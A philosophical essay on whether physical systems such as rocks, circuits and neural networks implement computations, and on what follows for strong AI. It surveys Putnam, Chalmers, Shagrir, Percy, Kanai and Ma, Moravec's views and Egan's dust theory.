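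They use a second circuit to show why the choice of translations matters. In this circuit, D1 compares the first two inputs, D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies D2. No part compares the last two inputs, but defining B2 as 1 whenever D1 and D2 are equal, and 0 otherwise, always gives the correct value. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so B2 is 0. However, setting B1 requires fixing D1 and rewiring D2 to depend only on the last two inputs. Many people would say that the second circuit does not run the first one's program, but a generous enough set of translations implies that it does.

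### Every algorithm in every network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if we permit every translation. They proved that a neural network then runs every algorithm for the task it performs, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted, as all finite strings of text can.
2. No layer of the network loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different states.
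3. For every possible output, each layer has some state that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, for the algorithm's steps to fit inside it.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The result depends mostly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer preserves the whole input, a sufficiently complicated translation can calculate any intermediate value of any algorithm from it. If the layer can also produce any output, the translation can turn a changed value back into a state that leads to the answer the algorithm would give after that change.

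The result closely resembles Chalmers's roll of paper, which relied on a record of its inputs. It also revives Putnam's conclusion that internal steps make no difference, since any two large networks that do the same task would run the same algorithms. These networks have many separate parts and pass intervention tests, so neither requirement prevents this when translations are unlimited.

Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such translations in practice. They ran a network on one input, copied part of its translated internal state into a run on another input, and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's prediction. A translation's score is the percentage of test cases that matched. They compared rotations with more flexible translations computed by invertible neural networks.

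One set of tests used a small network trained on the pairs task, with lists of numbers instead of pictures. With rotations, the scores for two of the algorithms fell sharply in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the information was easier to find earlier in the network. With flexible translations, the scores were close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the information depended on the translation. A third algorithm, which copies the first input and then works out the answer in one step, scored about 50% with every translation, roughly what guessing would give on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their translation network, because the first input does seem to be present in the layers.

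They also tested Pythia language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody. The model has to predict "Juana". The algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one.

| Network | Can it do the task? | Score with a flexible translation |
|---|---|---|
| trained pairs network | yes | nearly perfect for two of three algorithms |
| untrained pairs network | no | over 80% |
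| largest Pythia model tested, trained | yes | nearly perfect |
| Pythia models of every size, untrained | no | 100% |

An untrained network has random settings and has learned nothing, so the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task, doesn't cover it. These scores are therefore separate evidence. Most likely, the translation had learned the task and was using the network as a supply of distinct states, much as Putnam used the rock. The scores were low when the test sentences contained names absent from training, so the translation had not found a general method either.

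Restricting translations to rotations avoids the trivial result. But it assumes networks store information in this simple way, and there is evidence that some don't. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without such an assumption there is no principled way to balance a translation's complexity against its accuracy. Barta and Almond had the same difficulty deciding how long a mapping could be.

### Good explanations and real programs

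Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but keep their definition. If a translation lets us control a network exactly as the algorithm predicts, they see nothing else that a purely causal account of implementation could require. They are inclined to say that the network really implements all the algorithms, but that few of these implementations explain anything. They also stress that the translations were hard to find, although this was true mainly for the algorithm that copies its first input.

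Geiger and colleagues think a good explanation should predict what a system will do in new situations. Suppose a child passes the pairs test with shapes and faces. If she compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, she should also pass with arrows pointing up and down, as long as she can tell the arrows apart. A translation fitted to the original pictures gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues suggest that an algorithm is more likely to predict new behaviour if its variables match the way the system itself works. They also suggest that the right limits on translations may differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

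This is a sensible position for a scientist who wants to understand a network, and the failure with new names supports it. But it isn't enough for strong AI, because Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations depend on the goals and background knowledge of the people who use them. If running the right program produces a mind, whether the mind exists can't depend on which program is most useful to us. And if we count every implementation, a machine that behaves like a person runs every program for that behaviour that fits inside it, so strong AI again implies that the right behaviour is enough for a mind.

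### Intrinsic computational functionalism

Two papers from June 2026 try to identify structure that a system has regardless of who describes it. Ma and Kanai argue for what they call intrinsic computational functionalism, the view that if computation produces consciousness, it must be computation that a system performs because of its own organisation. In reply to Searle, they separate three choices we make in describing a computer.

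Describing a system as computing involves three choices. The first is the choice of labels. The same series of voltages could stand for Beethoven's Fifth or for share prices, and Ma and Kanai agree with Searle that the observer decides which. The second is the choice of boundaries, variables and interventions, such as whether to describe a brain by its neurons' firing rates or by the voltages across their membranes. Scientists make this choice too, but unlike a label, it can be wrong, because it leads to predictions about interventions that may fail. The third is the level of detail, which Ma and Kanai call the grain. They think the system determines the grain once we have fixed the variables and interventions. For example, we could select the level at which we learn most from an intervention about what the system will do next.

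They then give two criteria that any computation must meet if it is to matter for consciousness:

- **It doesn't depend on names.** If we rename the system's variables without changing how they behave, the computation must stay the same. A triangle similarly remains a triangle if we swap the axes of the graph.
- **It belongs to an organised set of parts.** The parts must constrain one another, and the system must respond to interventions in a way that reflects this organisation.

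A strip of two metals bends reliably when heated, but it has only one relevant variable and fails the second criterion. A table of stored answers also fails, because changing one entry doesn't affect the others, whereas changing one part of the original system would affect its other parts. Ma and Kanai describe a small network that settles into stored patterns and meets both criteria, but they don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness. The criteria are only necessary conditions, so they don't identify a program that would be sufficient for a mind.

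In the companion paper on simulated brains, Kanai and Ma distinguish implementing a program from intrinsically realising it. Implementing a program requires only a mapping that meets the counterfactual condition. To intrinsically realise it, the system must also treat the physical states that the mapping groups together as one state, so that the grouping affects what the system does. The table applies their five conditions for such a grouping to Putnam's rock.

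| Condition | Putnam's mapping for the rock |
|---|---|
| Physical processes inside the system produce the transitions | Fails: Putnam relies on signals from outside to keep the states distinct |
| Interventions change the states in a lawful way | Fails: a small push could send the rock into a state with no label |
| Renaming the variables changes nothing | Passes: the same total states belong to A whatever we call them |
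| Each group has its own causal role | Fails: s1 and s3 have no shared role apart from their label |
| The present group, the input and any intervention determine the next group | Fails: s7 belongs to A but leads to no labelled state |

Kanai and Ma say that an arbitrary mapping like Putnam's fails their conditions, but they don't go through each one. On this reading, the condition about names does nothing to exclude the rock. The other four conditions exclude it, and they resemble the requirements Chalmers introduced in 1996.

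In their new paper, Kanai and Ma describe a machine with two bits, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the xor of the old x and an input. The machine outputs x. One copy stores the bits in two registers that it overwrites at each step. Another is a long circuit with separate parts for each step, and a third looks up each output in a table. All three can give the same outputs. But to hold y at 1 for ten steps, we need to fix only one register in the first copy and ten separate parts in the circuit. The table need not have any part that corresponds to y. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the copy with registers has the same internal structure as the original machine. They leave open whether this difference matters for consciousness.

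### Whether the criteria fit only the expected answers

The emphasis on interventions has good independent support. Neuroscientists stimulate or disable parts of the brain to find out what those parts do, and programmers change variables to find faults in software. Both groups adopted these methods for reasons unrelated to whether rocks have minds. Kanai and Ma also apply the same conditions to rocks, films of brains and lookup tables, instead of excluding each one by a separate rule.

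The details are less secure, as the clock hand that we read as a three-bit counter, with positions numbered from 0 to 7, suggests. To set b1 to 1 without changing the other bits, we move the hand from 0 to 2, 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 5 to 7. After any of these moves, the clock continues exactly as the counter would. The clock therefore passes every test by intervention, even though it has only one moving part, and it appears to meet all five conditions if we treat each position as a separate group.

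Chalmers's requirement of separate regions and Mallah's limits on information both exclude this clock. To exclude it, Kanai and Ma would have to say that moving the hand two places is not an "admissible" way of changing b1. They define admissible interventions as those that belong to the system's own physical organisation, but this doesn't settle whether moving the hand counts. They also allow a real unit to be a combination of hardware elements, so they can't exclude the clock just by requiring each bit to have its own piece of metal.

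Another doubt concerns Kanai and Ma's treatment of Olympia, Maudlin's machine with idle standby parts. They claim that the idle parts fail the conditions on interventions and names. But if we pulled the block out of one of the idle copies of Klara, the copy would start running and lawfully change what happened next. The requirement that parts be active therefore looks like an extra condition. They justify it by pointing out that removing an idle part leaves the present activity unchanged. This is a good reason only if experience depends on activity alone, which is what the dispute about Olympia was over.

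Both papers admit that some choices remain. Ma and Kanai have no rule for deriving a system's boundary and variables from the system itself, and different theories of consciousness select the level of detail in different ways. Ma and Kanai reply that experiments can test these choices. But a description of a computer's circuits and a description of its software, for example, can both make accurate predictions, so experiments would not eliminate either. Kanai and Ma allow a system to support consciousness at several levels at once. They don't yet have a method for extracting the relevant structure from an arbitrary object.

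The papers show that Searle moved too quickly from arbitrary labels to the claim that nothing about a computer's organisation is objective. Which voltages open a gate is a physical fact, just like which muscles move the blood. Searle could still refuse to call such facts computation. Ma and Kanai accept that people who use the word only for symbols interpreted from outside may see their view as a different one. Strong AI would then be a claim about causal patterns, whether or not we call them computation. Searle always accepted that a machine could think if it had the relevant causal powers of the brain, so he would have to explain why the pattern isn't one of those powers.

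## What follows if one system runs several computations

A restriction on mappings can rule out rocks running programs and still leave a laptop or a brain running several at once. This problem is separate from triviality, because the system is a computer and the only doubt is how many programs it runs. Putnam's theorem raised two worries, that a rock might have your mind and that your brain might have other minds besides yours. Shagrir thinks Chalmers's conditions remove only the first.

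Some overlap is harmless. Anything that runs a complex program usually runs simpler ones too. For example, the three-bit counter also runs a one-bit program that switches between 0 and 1. The difficult case is a system that runs two equally complex programs, each of them enough for a mind.

### One gate, two functions

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output depends on its inputs in a fixed way. The gate in the table has two inputs, and its output is high (5 volts) only when both inputs are high.

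| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High read as 1 | High read as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the gate computes AND, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings cover every possible input and fit the same causal structure, so the counterfactual condition doesn't rule out either one.

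Bishop and Nasuto's *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) uses this gate to argue that computation can't ground consciousness. A gate computes AND or OR only relative to a mapping that an observer picks, and they hold that the same must be true of any machine built from gates. They conclude that computational structure has no significance of its own, whereas a conscious experience occurs whether or not anyone interprets it.

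A supporter of strong AI can reply that the two readings differ only in their names for the voltages. Similarly, if we read "up" as 0 instead of 1, the three levers that count from 0 to 7 count down from 7 to 0, but the same linkages still move the same levers at the same moments. The supporter can say that programs which differ only in their labels are the same program for the purpose of having a mind, so both readings describe one mind. This is a small amendment to the hypothesis, and accounts like Ma and Kanai's already include it.

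Bishop and Nasuto answer that "the right causal organisation" still describes a class of systems, and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. But the same objection applies to their own view that consciousness depends on a metabolism that maintains itself. That phrase also describes a class of systems, yet nobody concludes that a cell is alive only relative to an observer. Bishop and Nasuto also argue that a living thing has a stake in its own survival, which a machine with the same causal organisation might lack. That may be a good reason to reject strong AI, but it is separate from the argument about the gate.

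Bishop and Nasuto concede in a note that as a machine becomes more complex, it has fewer consistent readings, so a brain would be much less open to reinterpretation than a single gate. They think the remaining freedom still makes computation relative to an observer. They add that natural selection doesn't remove this freedom, because it favours mechanisms that help an organism survive and doesn't attach one computational description to them. How much this matters depends on whether the remaining readings ever differ in more than names.

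### Shagrir's three-voltage unit

Shagrir describes a unit whose interpretations differ in more ways. It emits 5–10 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5 volts, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. We can set the threshold above which a voltage counts as 1 at either 5 volts or 2.5 volts.

| Inputs | Output | 1 means above 5 V | 1 means above 2.5 V |
|---|---|---|---|
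| 1 V, 1 V | 1 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 V, 7 V | 3 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3 V, 3 V | 3 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 V, 7 V | 7 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The unit computes AND with the higher threshold and OR with the lower one. Each reading groups neighbouring voltages, so neither needs a strange collection of states like the one Putnam used for the rock.

He calls this unit P and adds another, S, which computes AND with either threshold. S emits 5–10 volts if both inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 if either input is below 2.5, and 2.5–5 volts otherwise. If four units are connected in the order S, P, S, P, the chain computes AND four times with the higher threshold. With the lower threshold, it computes AND, OR, AND, OR. Swapping 0s and 1s can't turn one of these sequences into the other, so the reply about names no longer works.

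In *Can a Brain Possess Two Minds* (2012), Shagrir argues that Chalmers's account allows a physical system to have two entire minds. He proposes building a large machine from units like these, each chosen so that the machine runs a program for a mind on one reading and another program of the same size on the other. The 0s and 1s in its memory can also be read in both ways. He admits he has no proof that this works for minds, partly because nobody knows which program a mind requires.

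The three-voltage version can't include an inverter, the gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Under the higher threshold, a 3-volt input counts as 0, so the inverter's output must be above 5 volts. Under the lower threshold, the same input counts as 1, so the output must be below 2.5 volts, and no output can be both. No combination of AND and OR gates can replace an inverter, and even the three-bit counter needs one, since b0 changes at every step.

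One of Shagrir's own examples fails for the same reason. It is a unit meant to compute XOR with the higher threshold and NAND (the opposite of AND) with the lower one. When both inputs are 3 volts, the unit emits between 2.5 and 5 volts. With the lower threshold, both inputs and the output count as 1, but NAND should give 0 when both inputs are 1.

Four voltage levels would repair the construction. If they are numbered 0 to 3, one reading can count levels 2 and 3 as the bit 1, while the other counts levels 1 and 3 as the bit 1. Each pair of bits then has its own level, so a unit can combine any two gates. For example, an inverter for both readings would exchange level 0 with 3 and level 1 with 2. But a machine built this way looks like two computers sharing the same wires, as two telephone calls can share a cable, so it is less surprising that it could have two minds.

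Shagrir's conclusion therefore holds, but only for a carefully designed machine. He doesn't claim that ordinary brains work like this, and he allows that most physical systems may run only one program of a given complexity. So the reply that brains resist reinterpretation may well be true of the brains we know. But it doesn't apply to the designed machine, and defenders of strong AI still have to say how many minds that machine would have.

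Matthias Scheutz proposed a stricter account that starts from the program capturing a system's whole causal structure at the level of some fixed physical theory. For Shagrir's unit P, that program is a gate with three values. The AND and OR readings both follow from it, so Scheutz's account still accepts both. We could add a rule that only the fullest program can produce a mind. Shagrir calls this ad hoc, because a woman would then no longer count as having a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two.

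### Whether the surroundings choose a reading

A system's connections to the world may sometimes decide which program it runs, but they can also leave the question open. If we connect the unit P to a mechanical arm that moves whenever the output is above 2.5 volts, the OR reading seems correct. A different arm might stay still below 2.5 volts, move slightly between 2.5 and 5, and move a long way above 5. Shagrir points out that we can then count either any movement or only a large movement as 1, so the arm's movement is as ambiguous as the voltage.

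A supporter of strong AI could insist that inputs and outputs be particular physical things, such as movements of flesh and bone. But then a robot with metal arms could never run the same program as a person, and the supporter would have to give up the idea that the material doesn't matter.

Piccinini suggests looking at the task the system performs in its environment, including which outside events cause which inside ones. Shagrir replies that this can mean two things. If the environment determines which of the system's programs produces a mind, running the program isn't sufficient for having a mind, and strong AI is false. If the environment is part of the program, we can reinterpret it along with everything else.

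Shagrir has also argued that what a system's states represent sometimes determines what it computes. *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* discusses his example of a system that moves an arm when at least one of two sensors is stimulated. Like the other semantic accounts, Shagrir's needs a source of meaning besides the program.

A program's purpose seems to depend on its surroundings. Bishop and Nasuto mention a chess program that could equally control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation, with each lamp standing for a square of the board. They say there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from how people use it. But the program goes through the same steps in both cases, and strong AI is a claim about those steps.

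### Percy's three choices and the trilemma

Percy (2024) argues in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* that any claim that a system runs a program depends on three arbitrary choices: what the system's states mean, where the system ends, and which of its inputs and outputs count.

In his example of an unclear boundary, a laptop displays a maths question, and a robot reads it, works out the answer and speaks it aloud to a blind user. For that user, the laptop and robot together are the system that answers the question. Someone else might say that there are two systems running two programs. The physical facts don't determine which description is right, because the chain of causes runs from the keyboard through the laptop and the robot to the user's ears, and continues beyond them.

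Percy uses a circuit with two inputs and two outputs to show that the computation depends on which of them we consider. Output A alone computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. Output B alone computes AND, which is 1 when both are. Together, the outputs add two one-digit binary numbers. If we hold one input at 1, output A reverses the other input and output B copies it.

Percy thinks computational theories of consciousness attract people for three reasons:

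- **Causal relevance:** the computation that produces consciousness also does something useful.
- **Substrate neutrality:** any material that can run the program will do.
- **Assignment discrimination:** only a modest number of physical systems are conscious.

His trilemma is that every such theory he examines has to weaken at least one of these. Theories based on causal structure are unaffected by a change in what the states mean. They could also be unaffected by the choice of inputs and outputs if they accepted every choice, provided that the program for a mind is complicated enough to be rare. Percy warns against assuming that any large object must contain that program. A billion grains of sand can form an enormous number of patterns, but the grains have little effect on one another, so few of the patterns are mechanisms.

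Percy finds the boundary harder to settle. We could let a physical feature such as an electromagnetic field mark the edge of a mind, but then a computer without the right kind of field couldn't have a mind. Integrated information theory counts only the most conscious system in any overlapping set. Percy objects that being the most conscious has no effects beyond those the mechanism already has, and that the theory still implies that very simple things are dimly conscious. If we accept every boundary, a person together with a river also runs the person's program. A rule favouring the fullest program wouldn't exclude the combined system, because its program includes the person's.

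The river example is less worrying than it sounds, because the person's program runs only once wherever we draw the system's boundary. A radio playing in a house doesn't become two radios because we can also draw a line around the garden. Percy considers this reply and notes that a brain probably has more parts than it needs. If your brain could lose any one of a billion neurons and still run a program sufficient for a mind, your head contains a billion slightly smaller systems that each seem to be sufficient for a mind. Each leaves out a different neuron, so they are not the same system with a larger boundary, and strong AI leaves open whether they share a mind.

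### Accepting several minds

Chalmers accepts that the same piece of matter can have more than one mind, and says a powerful future computer might do so by running two AI programs at once. Some people may already have two minds. WashU's *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains* describes Elizabeth Schechter's view that a person has two minds after surgeons disconnect the hemispheres of their brain. But these minds would belong to different halves of the brain, whereas the minds in Shagrir's machine would use the same parts at the same time.

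The problem also arises for non-computational theories. In *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, Blackmon (2016) argues that if minds depend on the intrinsic physical properties of things like brains, typical brains host many minds at once. Some patients still function after losing a hemisphere, though with impairments. If the remaining half is enough for a mind, it is hard to see why it wasn't enough before the operation.

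Shagrir thinks two minds in one system would be much more troubling than Chalmers allows. He imagines a machine that runs two copies of the same program in different states, so that one mind sees an entirely red ball and the other an entirely blue one. Neither mind has to know about the other. He calls such extra minds deluded, because their experiences don't fit their surroundings, and says they have no effect on what the system does. If they exist, you would need some reason to think you aren't one of them.

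He also thinks they threaten the idea that minds depend on physical states, since one physical state would come with both experiences. This objection is weaker, because the machine's physical state could still determine that both minds exist and what each sees. His remaining objection is that if a brain runs several programs that are each enough for a mind, a psychologist who finds one of them still won't know which program explains the behaviour of the person in the laboratory.

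Percy ends by recommending that computational theorists accept a great many minds. He suspects that our reluctance comes from an ability that evolved for dealing with people and animals, whose reactions matter to us, and that this ability is a poor guide to what else might be conscious. He adds that we may owe these minds little if we can't interact with them or find out what is good or bad for them.

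## What an extreme version of the hypothesis would claim

"Extreme" has no settled definition in the debate about strong AI. Here, as before, it means strong AI with no restriction on mappings. The philosopher Aaron Sloman drew a related distinction between two readings of the hypothesis. On the stronger reading, the mere occurrence of a certain pattern of processes is enough for mental states. On the weaker reading, something must also produce those processes in the right sort of way. Sloman thought Searle attacked the stronger reading while most of his critics defended the weaker one, which Sloman called "weak strong AI". *Weak Strong AI*, a reply to the Chinese room, uses the same label for a different claim, that computers can achieve some cases of understanding.

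The three levers that count from 0 to 7 can illustrate Sloman's distinction. Their linkages make each number follow from the last. Suppose we remove the linkages and set each lever every second by tossing a coin. Starting from 0, the levers have a one in eight chance of showing the right number at each step, so they will count correctly up to 7 about once in two million attempts. When they do, the pattern occurs without any number in it causing the next. If the counter were a program for a mind, the levers would then have a mind according to the stronger reading but not the weaker one.

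*The emperor's real mind* (1992), Sloman's review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, distinguished eight versions of strong AI. Sloman thought the excessively strong ones, which Searle and Penrose had attacked, were not worth defending or attacking. He held that intelligence depends on how a thing does what it does, so the organisation of the whole system matters more than the algorithm. Some people do defend very strong versions, however, so it helps to state exactly what those versions claim.

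### Four theses

Each of these theses gives a sufficient condition for a mind, so none of them rules out minds that come about in other ways.

1. Production thesis: a physical system has a mind if its states follow the right program's steps under an admissible mapping and the system produces those steps in the right way.
2. Occurrence thesis: a physical system has a mind if its states follow the right program's steps under an admissible mapping, whatever produces them.
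3. Extreme version: a physical system has a mind if its states follow the right program's steps under any mapping at all.
4. No-run thesis: the mind that the right program describes exists even if no physical system ever runs the program.

The table applies them to four cases, again pretending that the counter is a program for a mind.

| Case | Production thesis | Occurrence thesis | Extreme version | No-run thesis |
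|---|---|---|---|---|
| levers with linkages | has a mind | has a mind | has a mind | the mind exists anyway |
| levers set by lucky coin tosses | no verdict | has a mind | has a mind | the mind exists anyway |
| rock with Putnam's mapping | no verdict | no verdict | has a mind | the mind exists anyway |
| no physical objects at all | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict | the mind exists anyway |

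The extreme version implies the occurrence thesis, which implies the production thesis, because each drops a condition that the next one imposes. Chalmers and Mallah require the right production in their definitions of an admissible mapping, so for them the production and occurrence theses are equivalent. They differ for someone who judges mappings only by length, because the same short mapping fits both sets of levers.

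Under the no-run thesis, a mind exists but need not belong to any object, so the thesis doesn't imply that a rock has a mind. Nor does the extreme version imply the no-run thesis, because in a universe without objects there would be nothing to map. But by Putnam's theorem, a single rock matches every program without inputs. So if at least one rock exists, the two theses imply that the same minds exist for these programs, and they differ only on whether the rock has them. Of the four theses, only the extreme version, combined with Putnam's theorem, implies that every rock has all of these minds.

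### From rocks to nothing at all

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepts both the extreme version and the no-run thesis. *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) begins with a simulated person in a simulated world that has no link to the outside. The person would not notice whether the program ran slowly, quickly or with long pauses, or whether it stored its numbers in binary or in Roman numerals. A weather simulation has to stay in a form that somebody can turn into a forecast with reasonable effort. Moravec sees no such limit on a simulation that contains its own observer, because the observer experiences the simulated world whether or not anyone outside can read the simulation.

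He then argues that an object encodes a simulation if some decoding turns the object's states into a recognisable form. Faster computers, new mathematics or an alien translator might make possible a decoding that nobody can manage now, so he finds no obvious point at which to stop and accepts every decoding that is mathematically possible. One such decoding is an enormous table that lists what an observer in some other world would see at each tick of a clock. There is a table like this for every world, and a similar decoding interprets the motion of a rock's atoms as a self-aware mind. Moravec expects that we will never find these minds among all the meaningless interpretations of the rock. He says that they still make complete sense to themselves, and that from their point of view we are lost in chaos.

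Up to this point, Moravec's argument is the extreme version of the hypothesis. He moves on to the no-run thesis by noticing that the clock is unnecessary, since anyone could read the table at any pace without it. Rather than conclude that the clock was never simulating anything, he adopts Plato's view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks of them, and extends it to minds. On this view, a brain, a robot and a book describing what the robot does give us different ways of looking at a mind that exists anyway.

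*Mathematical Consciousness*, a blog post, applies the same reasoning to a number. It asks whether a number written down to record a simulated mind could be conscious, then points out that the number exists even if nobody writes it down. Its author expects most readers to think this refutes the idea that simulations can be conscious, but accepts the conclusion.

Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) contains a similar idea, the dust theory. The character Paul Durham runs a Copy, a computer simulation of himself, and computes some of its moments out of order. The Copy still experiences time running forwards. Durham comes to believe that the states of a mind can be scattered through space and time like dust, in any order, and still make up one continuous experience. According to the theory, every arrangement of the dust that contains observers is a world for those observers.

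*Dust*, a reader's criticism of the novel, objects that nobody could calculate the Copy's final state, including its memories, without first calculating the intermediate states. Egan agrees in *The Dust Theory*, his page of answers to readers' questions, that this would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests that Durham could have calculated the intermediate states in an obscure code and treated only the ordinary code as official. He also admits that the experiment would prove nothing. The Copy's final state depends only on its initial state, so the Copy would report an ordinary ten seconds whatever the order of the calculation.

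Other readers told Egan that a series of states could be conscious only if the states really caused one another. He replied that, according to the dust theory, causality is only correlation between states. Even if that is right, a correlation has to hold across many cases. We say that striking matches causes flames because flames generally follow. If we pick one event from anywhere in the universe for each moment of a life, we have no reason to expect similar events elsewhere to have similar successors.

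Paul Almond, whose exchange with Silas Barta took place under steven0461's 2009 post, literally accepts universal realisation, the claim that every object realises every program. He pointed out that Egan's theory still needs a universe whose pieces can be rearranged. Almond's own view, that every interpretation produces a real object, doesn't need one, because an algorithm with no input can still describe objects, which other algorithms can then interpret. So minds need no data, and Almond concludes that some physical reality has to exist. His conclusion follows only if describing an object by an algorithm is enough to make it real, and most critics would deny that it is.

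Still, the step from the extreme version to the no-run thesis has some logic. Putnam's mapping uses the rock only as a supply of distinct states, so someone who thinks such a supply is enough for a mind will find it hard to explain why the mind needs the rock. Critics use the same fact to argue that the rock isn't running anything.

### Whether every cut-off is arbitrary

The main argument for dropping all restrictions, which Almond made to Barta, is that any cut-off looks arbitrary. If adding one bit to a mapping can't abolish a mind, we can keep adding bits until even a rock counts as having one.

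But the same reasoning would show that one grain of sand is a heap, since removing a single grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. The line between systems that run programs and systems that don't might be vague in the same way, with laptops clearly on one side, rocks clearly on the other, and no definite answer for a few odd machines in between.

Moravec compares people who dismiss the rock's minds with people who hear a foreign language as gibberish. The comparison is weak, because someone who works out a dictionary from one conversation can use it to follow the next, but a table for a rock's last minute is no help in interpreting its next minute. A short mapping that would work for both may not exist, however much computers or mathematics improve. Fewer than one in 500 strings of bits of a given length have a description at least ten bits shorter, because there are not enough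 short descriptions. So if the movements of a wall's molecules have no pattern that matches WordStar, there is no short mapping between them to find.

People who can't accept borderline cases of having a mind could suppose there is an exact line nobody has discovered. A lump of uranium, for example, can sustain a chain reaction only above a certain mass, and the figure looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the physics. But no theory explains why a mind should begin at one length of mapping and not another. This is a gap in accounts that rely on a cut-off, though it gives us no reason to think that rocks have minds.

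### Dancing with pixies

Bishop argues that we should reject strong AI altogether because it implies that rocks have minds. He introduced the argument in *Dancing with pixies* (2002), and *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?* (2009) explains it with a wheel that Alan Turing described. The wheel has three positions, Q1, Q2 and Q3, and moves forward one position at each tick unless a brake is on. If it starts at Q1 and the brake is on for two ticks and then off for three, it goes through Q1, Q1, Q1, Q2, Q3, Q1.

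Once we know when the brake will be on, the wheel's behaviour is a single sequence of states. A wheel with six positions and no brake can match that sequence if we label positions 1, 2, 3 and 6 as Q1, position 4 as Q2 and position 5 as Q3. We could label six successive states of a rock in the same way.

Bishop then returns to his supposedly conscious robot. When its input is fixed, its program also follows a single sequence of states, and every open physical system matches that sequence under some mapping. So if running the program makes the robot conscious, conscious minds are everywhere. Bishop finds this form of panpsychism implausible given what we know from science about the physical world, so he rejects the assumption that the program makes the robot conscious.

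Bishop's argument requires less of the rock than Putnam's, because the rock only has to match one run with known inputs. But the argument also requires a stronger assumption about minds, that matching one run is enough to have one. Anyone who holds the extreme version already assumes this, but supporters of the production thesis don't. To persuade them, Bishop has to use his other argument, that deleting a robot's unused transitions can't change its experience.

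Besides Chalmers's reply to that argument, Bishop reports one from Ron Chrisley. Deleting an unused branch also requires removing or changing the instruction that checks which branch to take. The original robot carried out that check at every such point, so the two robots differ in their physical activity, and their experiences could differ without violating Maudlin's principle that only activity matters. This is a good reply for ordinary computers, which do perform such checks, but it wouldn't apply to a machine whose unused parts stay completely idle.

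Douglas Hofstadter raised a different objection, that we can write this sort of mapping only after the robot's run has finished. Bishop answers that we can run the robot twice with the same input. The robot should have the same experience both times, and we can use the first run to predict its states in the second. That answer works for the plain wheel, because we also know its positions in advance, but with a rock we would still have to wait to see which physical states it entered before we could label them.

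None of this troubles Moravec, who accepts that the pixies exist, along with some disturbing moral consequences. If all suffering already exists in the abstract, somebody who runs a sealed-off simulation of people in agony hasn't created their pain and is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist whose characters suffer. Moravec thinks cruelty still matters because of its effects on our own future, including the chance that the victims will escape. Many people will find this view repugnant. That doesn't make it false, but it makes good evidence more important.

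### If every disordered experience also occurs

Egan says he takes the dust theory "not very seriously", although he has yet to hear a convincing refutation of it on purely logical grounds. He objects on empirical grounds that our universe is far more orderly, and its laws far simpler, than observers need to have a lasting sense of their own existence. If every arrangement containing such observers occurred, those with chaotic events around the observers would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one, and we would be extraordinarily lucky to see uniform laws.

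Suppose you only ever observe whether the sun rises, and you have done so for 20 days. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible records, and only one has a sunrise every day. With no restriction on mappings, every rock contains a mind for each record. If all these minds count equally, your 20 sunrises were a coincidence with a probability of about one in a million. You also can't use them to predict whether the sun will rise tomorrow, because only half of the minds that remember 20 sunrises will see another.

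*Getting Over Dust Theory*, a LessWrong post, questions Egan's reasons for dismissing the theory, and a commenter there suggests that lawful simulations might have a higher density of observers. This may well be true where observers have to evolve, since evolution needs stable conditions. But an unrestricted mapping can begin with a fully formed person who has false memories of a past, so its observers don't have to evolve.

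The disordered minds also undermine the case for the extreme version. Putnam's theorem relies on physics, including the claim that signals from outside keep a rock from repeating a state. We believe this physics because we remember experiments, books and teachers. If the extreme version is true, countless minds have the same memories in worlds where the experiments never happened. If you think you are equally likely to be any of them, you can't trust what you remember about physics, and you lose your reason to believe the theorem. The extreme version could still be true, but nobody could consistently believe it on this evidence.

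The no-run thesis doesn't depend on the physics of rocks, so it avoids part of this problem. But it implies that just as many disordered minds exist, and someone who can't trust their memory can't trust a long chain of philosophical reasoning either.

### Whether a measure helps

These arguments about disorder depend on counting every mind equally. The extreme version is only a claim about which minds exist, so its supporters can add a measure that gives some minds more weight. Moravec favours the simplest worlds. He says we are more likely to stumble across a small number like 5 than a particular large one like 53,783,425,456, because the large one requires more digits to fall into place. In *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes*, a mailing-list message, Moravec (1999) similarly argues that the totality of all universes takes no information to construct, but that each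 of us is most likely to be in one that takes very little.

With weights like these, order is much less surprising. For example, the rule "the sun rises every day until day 1,001, and then never again" needs about ten more bits than "the sun rises every day", because it has to include the number 1,001. If each bit halves a rule's weight, the longer rule has roughly a thousandth of the weight of the shorter one, so you can reasonably expect a sunrise tomorrow.

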